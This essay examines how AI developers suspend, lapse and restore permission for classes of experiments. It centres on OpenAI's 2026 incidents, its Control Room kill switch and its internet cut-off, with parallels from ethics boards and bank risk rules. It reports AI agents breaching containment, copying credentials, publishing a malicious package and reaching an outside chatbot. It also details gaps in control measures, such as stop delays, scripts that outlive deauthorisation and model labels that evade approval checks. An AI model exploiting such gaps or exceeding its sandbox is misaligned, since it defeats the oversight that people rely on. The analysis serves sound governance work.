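If stopping work cost $100,000 and the harm it could prevent cost $20 million (both invented figures), the threshold for stopping would be a 0.5% chance of harm. A company that suspended work exactly at that threshold would be responding to a false alarm 199 times out of 200, but each suspension would still be the right decision. After a few dozen false alarms, though, most people would stop taking the alerts seriously. Making each stop cheaper doesn't directly solve this, and may add false alarms by lowering the threshold, but a two-hour interruption annoys colleagues far less than a lost week.

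Lost research is the more serious objection. The classes most likely to be suspended are tests of dangerous capabilities, and a company that can't run them knows less about its own models. People could also abuse the power to suspend, since a team short of computing time has a motive to stop a rival's experiments, although the record of who stopped what should make that risky.

A suspended class of experiments should stay stopped until someone reinstates it. If the two people who can do that don't answer within a day, the question should go to somebody more senior. Suspensions shouldn't end automatically after a day, because a dangerous class would then restart whenever the reviewers were busy.

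### Ethics boards and bank risk staff

Under the US rules on research with human subjects (45 CFR 46.113), an ethics board can suspend or end its approval of a study if the researchers aren't following the board's requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The board has to state its reasons and promptly tell the researcher, officials of the institution and the head of the government agency involved.

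Researchers normally need the board's approval before changing a study, but they can act at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. Under section 46.112, the institution's leaders may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board hasn't.

An AI developer would need to add a third ground for suspension, which is that the evidence behind the approval no longer applies. This happens when Model B replaces Model A, even if the team is following every written requirement and nobody has been harmed. An ethics board's two grounds, broken requirements and harm, wouldn't clearly cover this case unless the approval was limited to certain models and the team broke that limit.

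Ethics boards are also slow, since their full decisions usually need a meeting. That delay matters more for an agent that can cross several networks in an afternoon than for a survey. AI developers would have to divide power the same way but decide faster.

Banks offer a closer parallel for the second line. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of banks' own mathematical models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are objective, understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. Risk control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could allow temporary use before the usual checks were complete, but only under further controls, such as limits on use and a deadline for finishing the checks.

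A developer could most easily miss the condition about influence. A second line whose members depend on research leaders for promotion has little authority in practice. Banks also have government examiners who can ask why nobody used that authority. AI developers have few outsiders in that position, although OpenAI's new assessors could ask similar questions.

### How an approval can lapse automatically

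One common case needs no judgement on the day. When a team registers a new base model, software can suspend the approvals that don't cover it, without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. It could work like this:

1. The training team enters the new checkpoint in a registry, with its digital fingerprint, its parent model and the training it has had since.
2. Software compares the entry with the model limit of every standing approval.
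3. Where an approval doesn't cover the checkpoint, the launch system refuses any job that combines the two.
4. The owner of each affected class gets a message and can apply for re-validation.

Automatic lapse mainly helps by making it socially easier to stop work. Under an ordinary suspension, somebody has to argue that a colleague's experiment is unsafe, often on incomplete evidence. With automatic lapse, the colleague has to ask for the approval back. An approval that doesn't lapse can become unsafe just because nobody reconsiders it. AISI, for example, accepted open internet access for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision in time as stronger ones arrived.

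A developer has to choose how much the lapse covers. It is usually enough to make the new model wait while the old one continues under its old approval. The developer could instead have the registration of a new model suspend the whole class, including runs on the old model. This makes sense if old and new agents share a service, since a tool or password left by the stronger model could change what the weaker one can do. It also makes sense if the new model's tests reveal a flaw in the old evidence, such as a set of puzzles that measured hacking ability poorly.

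Automatic lapse depends on a complete registry. Many software systems let people refer to a model by a label such as "latest", which engineers can point at a new checkpoint without changing the experiments that use it. If the launch system checks the label and not the fingerprint, the old model's approval will accidentally cover the new one. Someone could also load an unregistered checkpoint directly.

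If a big model release causes forty approvals to lapse on the same morning, executives may grant a blanket waiver to get everyone working again. SR 11-7's approach to exceptions is useful here, because a waiver with an end date and a limit on the number of runs does much less damage than an open-ended one.

OpenAI has most of the systems needed for this. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research workload that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that a job can get output from a model only if Control Room authorises the job. If each safety case also listed the checkpoints it covers, Control Room could refuse a job whose model had changed. The public descriptions of Control Room don't mention such a list, so it is unclear whether OpenAI does this.

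### Who has to tell whom that the model has changed

The training team is the first to know when a model has changed, so it should be responsible for registering the change. Software can then notify everyone who holds an affected approval. If the holders were responsible instead, each would have to keep checking whether the model had changed, and some would forget.

Besides the model's name, a useful notice would give the owner of the security-puzzle class the information they need about what training the model has had, whether it can reason for longer or use new tools, how it scored on relevant tests and whether anyone has seen it misbehave.

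Secrecy makes this harder, since a developer may not want every researcher to know about an unreleased model. But approval holders don't need the details to stop work when an approval lapses. A notice such as "Your approval doesn't cover this checkpoint. Ask the second line" reveals very little, and second-line staff can have wider access than the people they advise.

Outside testers are in a weaker position because they can't see the registry. If a developer replaces a checkpoint without changing its name, a tester may keep using a sandbox it validated against the old one. The developer should therefore have to notify testers before giving them access to the new checkpoint. Testers should also have to notify the developer of problems, as Irregular notified OpenAI in July, because a problem in one tester's environment may affect the same class elsewhere.

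The published duties to give notice of model changes mostly serve people other than the researchers who hold approvals. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework requires revised model reports, from which regulators and, to some extent, the public learn that a model has changed. A researcher with an approved class of experiments on an internal prototype could wait a long time to learn anything from these reports.

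### What OpenAI has published about its chain of command

OpenAI's formal arrangements have three levels. The Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the result. An appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* gives the details:

- Leadership, meaning the chief executive or somebody the chief executive names, appoints the group's members and its chair for terms of one year, which it can renew for members.
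- Leadership makes all final decisions and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
- The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary.
- If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response.

There's a decent argument for the rule against filibusters, since a committee that never meets shouldn't be able to block a decision, including a decision to stop. But the rule also allows leadership to let work continue while the group is still deliberating. This is nearly the reverse of section 46.112, under which an institution's leaders can't approve research that the ethics board hasn't approved.

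The group also aims to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That seems sensible for a product launch, but a targeted measure may be wrong for an experiment class whose failure nobody yet understands, because staff don't know which cause to target.

All of this concerns decisions about models. The rules that come closest to suspending an experiment class are newer ones that OpenAI wrote for emergencies and set out in its post of 18 August. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

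This is a good rule because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the responders had an explanation for the alert and no proof of harm, and the run continued. Under the new rule, an explanation would justify continuing only if it showed that the alert was false. The rule also protects responders, who can cite the time limit instead of defending a personal judgement.

It still has gaps. "Expected to" is weaker than "must", and the rule covers only the most severe alerts. OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing the alert is additional, so the full sequence can take an hour even if everyone does their job. Three teams also have to agree on who is in charge, which can take much of half an hour in the middle of the night.

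OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August, adds that the responders can end the experiments themselves. OpenAI was also building software to terminate an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short time, which would cover cases where the responders are asleep.

In the same report, OpenAI admitted that more work was needed on authority and promised to clarify "decision rights" for incidents in which models misbehave, including who may pause or terminate work, isolate systems and approve restoration. It also promised a severity scale defining which behaviours staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either. According to its November account of managing risk, a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage of development, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such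 decisions, but a stage is much bigger than an experiment class.

OpenAI is clearer about disclosure. Any employee can propose that the company make a safety failure public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company could give employees a similar right to suspend a class of experiments. An employee's objection would stop the class immediately, and the group would decide when it could resume.

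### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR lists commitments to halt development among the elements that developers' safety policies share, along with internal and external oversight. Developers usually commit to halting if a dangerous capability emerges before they have the right protections in place. Like OpenAI's, these commitments apply to a model and include little about the experiments on it.

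Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model could proceed. Anthropic then had to share the decision with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Requiring two people to make the decision is safer than requiring one, provided the officer is free to disagree with the chief executive.

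Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to review and approve a response plan. In the 2024 version, the company planned to pause deployment or development if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready.

None of the three companies appears to have published a rule on who can suspend a class of internal experiments. Somebody at Anthropic seems able to, since the company stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it began searching its transcripts for incidents, and froze changes to its training environments for a month in the spring. It is unclear from either episode whether an engineer could have done the same without asking an executive.

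### What OpenAI stopped after the Astra finding

OpenAI's record from July to November is the best public example of a developer withdrawing permission to run experiments. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, so it is more reliable about what the company stopped than about whether it stopped enough.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or restored |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stops running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools |
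| 7 August | Finds that Astra may have Critical cyber capability and requires monitoring for all its use with tools |
| By 18 August | Has paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment; largest planned run still on hold |
| 20 September | Stops training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Restarts them |
| 23 October | Announces that frontier training will have no live internet access |
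| 9 November | Announces Control Room |

The Astra finding of 7 August resembles the arrival of Model B more than any other entry in the table. Work that didn't meet the stricter controls lost its permission because of a test result alone.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but in mid-August it was still rewriting the document. OpenAI didn't halt all work on Astra, because some training and evaluation met the new security requirements.

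This may well have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, and the halt was meant to last only until adequate controls existed. But OpenAI defined the controls, judged whether they were adequate and wanted the work to continue, so an independent second line would be most valuable here.

Altman said the August slowdown followed from OpenAI's commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

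### Restoring workloads one by one

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI fairly quickly brought back code execution for models in a more limited and secure form, which let some kinds of work resume together. It then considered each remaining workload separately.

This order makes sense. If most experiments need only a basic tool, a company can make that tool safe once instead of repeating the same review hundreds of times. Reviewers can then focus on experiments with unusual needs.

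OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the hardened systems first, presumably because this research produces the evidence for restarting everything else, such as whether a monitor works or whether a model still tries to escape. Work that goes first should still be reviewed as strictly as the rest. OpenAI seems to have followed this principle, since it applied its strictest security to all cyber-related work, whatever the purpose.

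The restart on 7 July, before the intrusion, had gone much worse. OpenAI had spent two days removing a shared password, blocking vulnerable paths and restricting requests to its package service. These changes addressed flaws it had found, but they didn't cover the message board. A reinstatement form could require a statement from everyone who had noticed anything odd since the approval began. Collecting these statements would be tedious, but in July it might have brought the May observations to the right people.

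How a company stops work also affects whether it can restart safely. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Investigators need the storage to find out what happened. Cancelling credentials matters because a password that an agent has copied elsewhere still works after the agent has been shut down, unless it is cancelled.

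### The eleven days from 20 September

The September stop tested OpenAI's new rules. OpenAI had fixed the problem of 27 June, when responders saw the evidence and chose not to act. Detection and human review comfortably met the August targets, but the automatic stop failed and the training job kept running for hours.

OpenAI then went well beyond the affected job and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and had teams of agents search for other weaknesses. The breach was small, a few questions sent to an outside chatbot, and eleven days would have been excessive just to fix that route. OpenAI evidently treated the breach as evidence about its containment in general, and the further weaknesses the agents found suggest that it was right to do so.

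OpenAI has described the technical work behind the restart in some detail, but who approved it isn't public. A safety case gives the reasons for an approval, and it would be more useful to outsiders if it also named the approver.

### The end of live internet access

On 23 October OpenAI announced that frontier models will train without live internet access. This amounts to a revocation, since a team that wants access can't simply wait for a suspension to end. OpenAI had already moved at least some training offline before the September breach, and the announcement made that practice a general rule.

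OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what those would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. InfoCom reports one general condition, that the company must be able to prevent a model's unauthorised access to the internet at any time. This is a reasonable principle but a poor test for reinstatement, because nobody could say in advance what result would satisfy it. A tired committee could accept a team's argument that its safeguards are good enough.

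The rule also has exceptions. OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still need it. Complete isolation isn't yet feasible because certain monitoring and testing processes still require outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Each of those connections will need its own approval, with an owner and an expiry date, or people will forget to check it.

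### Tools that stop the work

The authority to stop a run is of little use if the mechanism for stopping it doesn't work. Before September, stopping a run at OpenAI could depend on code a particular researcher had written for it. The company has thousands of these programs and they change constantly, so they are poorly suited to hold a safety mechanism.

Control Room stops jobs at the inference engine, the software that runs the model and produces its output. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room issues it an identification number. The job sends that number with every request for output, and the engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. To stop the job, a person or a monitor marks its number as terminated, and the engine refuses any further requests from it.

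The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engine stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. The delay matters more when many agents are running. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each wrote 100 tokens a second, a figure chosen for illustration, they would produce 35 million tokens in 35 seconds.

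If Control Room fails, the engine refuses everything. This already applied to frontier research in mid-November and was due to cover other research within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system. Refusing by default is the right choice for security-puzzle experiments, though a software fault in one service can then halt a whole research programme.

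Control Room stops the model but may not stop what the model has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses authorisation. A script that an agent launched earlier could therefore carry on. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published would have stayed available to download even if somebody had stopped the model a second later. A full suspension also needs someone to cut network access, cancel credentials and clean up any effects on outside systems.

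OpenAI's August report described a further tool, then in development, to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, by agent or by type of evaluation. Only the last option matches the scope of a standing approval. In July, agents from several test runs shared one message board. Suspending the whole class would have stopped all of those runs, whereas if only one had been stopped, agents in the others could have kept using whatever that run's agents had posted.

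It is still unclear how well any of this works under pressure. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent performance tests and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. The last two figures would help other developers decide how many people should have the power to suspend.

### What the stops cost

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from securing its research but hasn't given a dollar amount. Known delays include two weeks without some reinforcement learning in the summer and eleven days without frontier training in the autumn. OpenAI also used computing power to monitor and attack its own systems, and it had to build a large indexed copy of the web for its models to practise on.

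If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(11/122), or about 6%, in eleven days. That figure probably overstates the loss from the autumn stop, since researchers could still analyse results and prepare the next runs, and the idle machines were used to test containment. It may understate the loss if the stop delayed a release when a competitor was about to launch.

Before OpenAI acted, some insiders expected cutting off the internet to be far more burdensome than it proved to be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, InfoCom reports. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI avoided most of that burden by cutting off only the models and leaving its staff connected. Anthropic had begun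 restricting its newer models' access to the open internet two weeks earlier, so OpenAI wasn't entirely alone.
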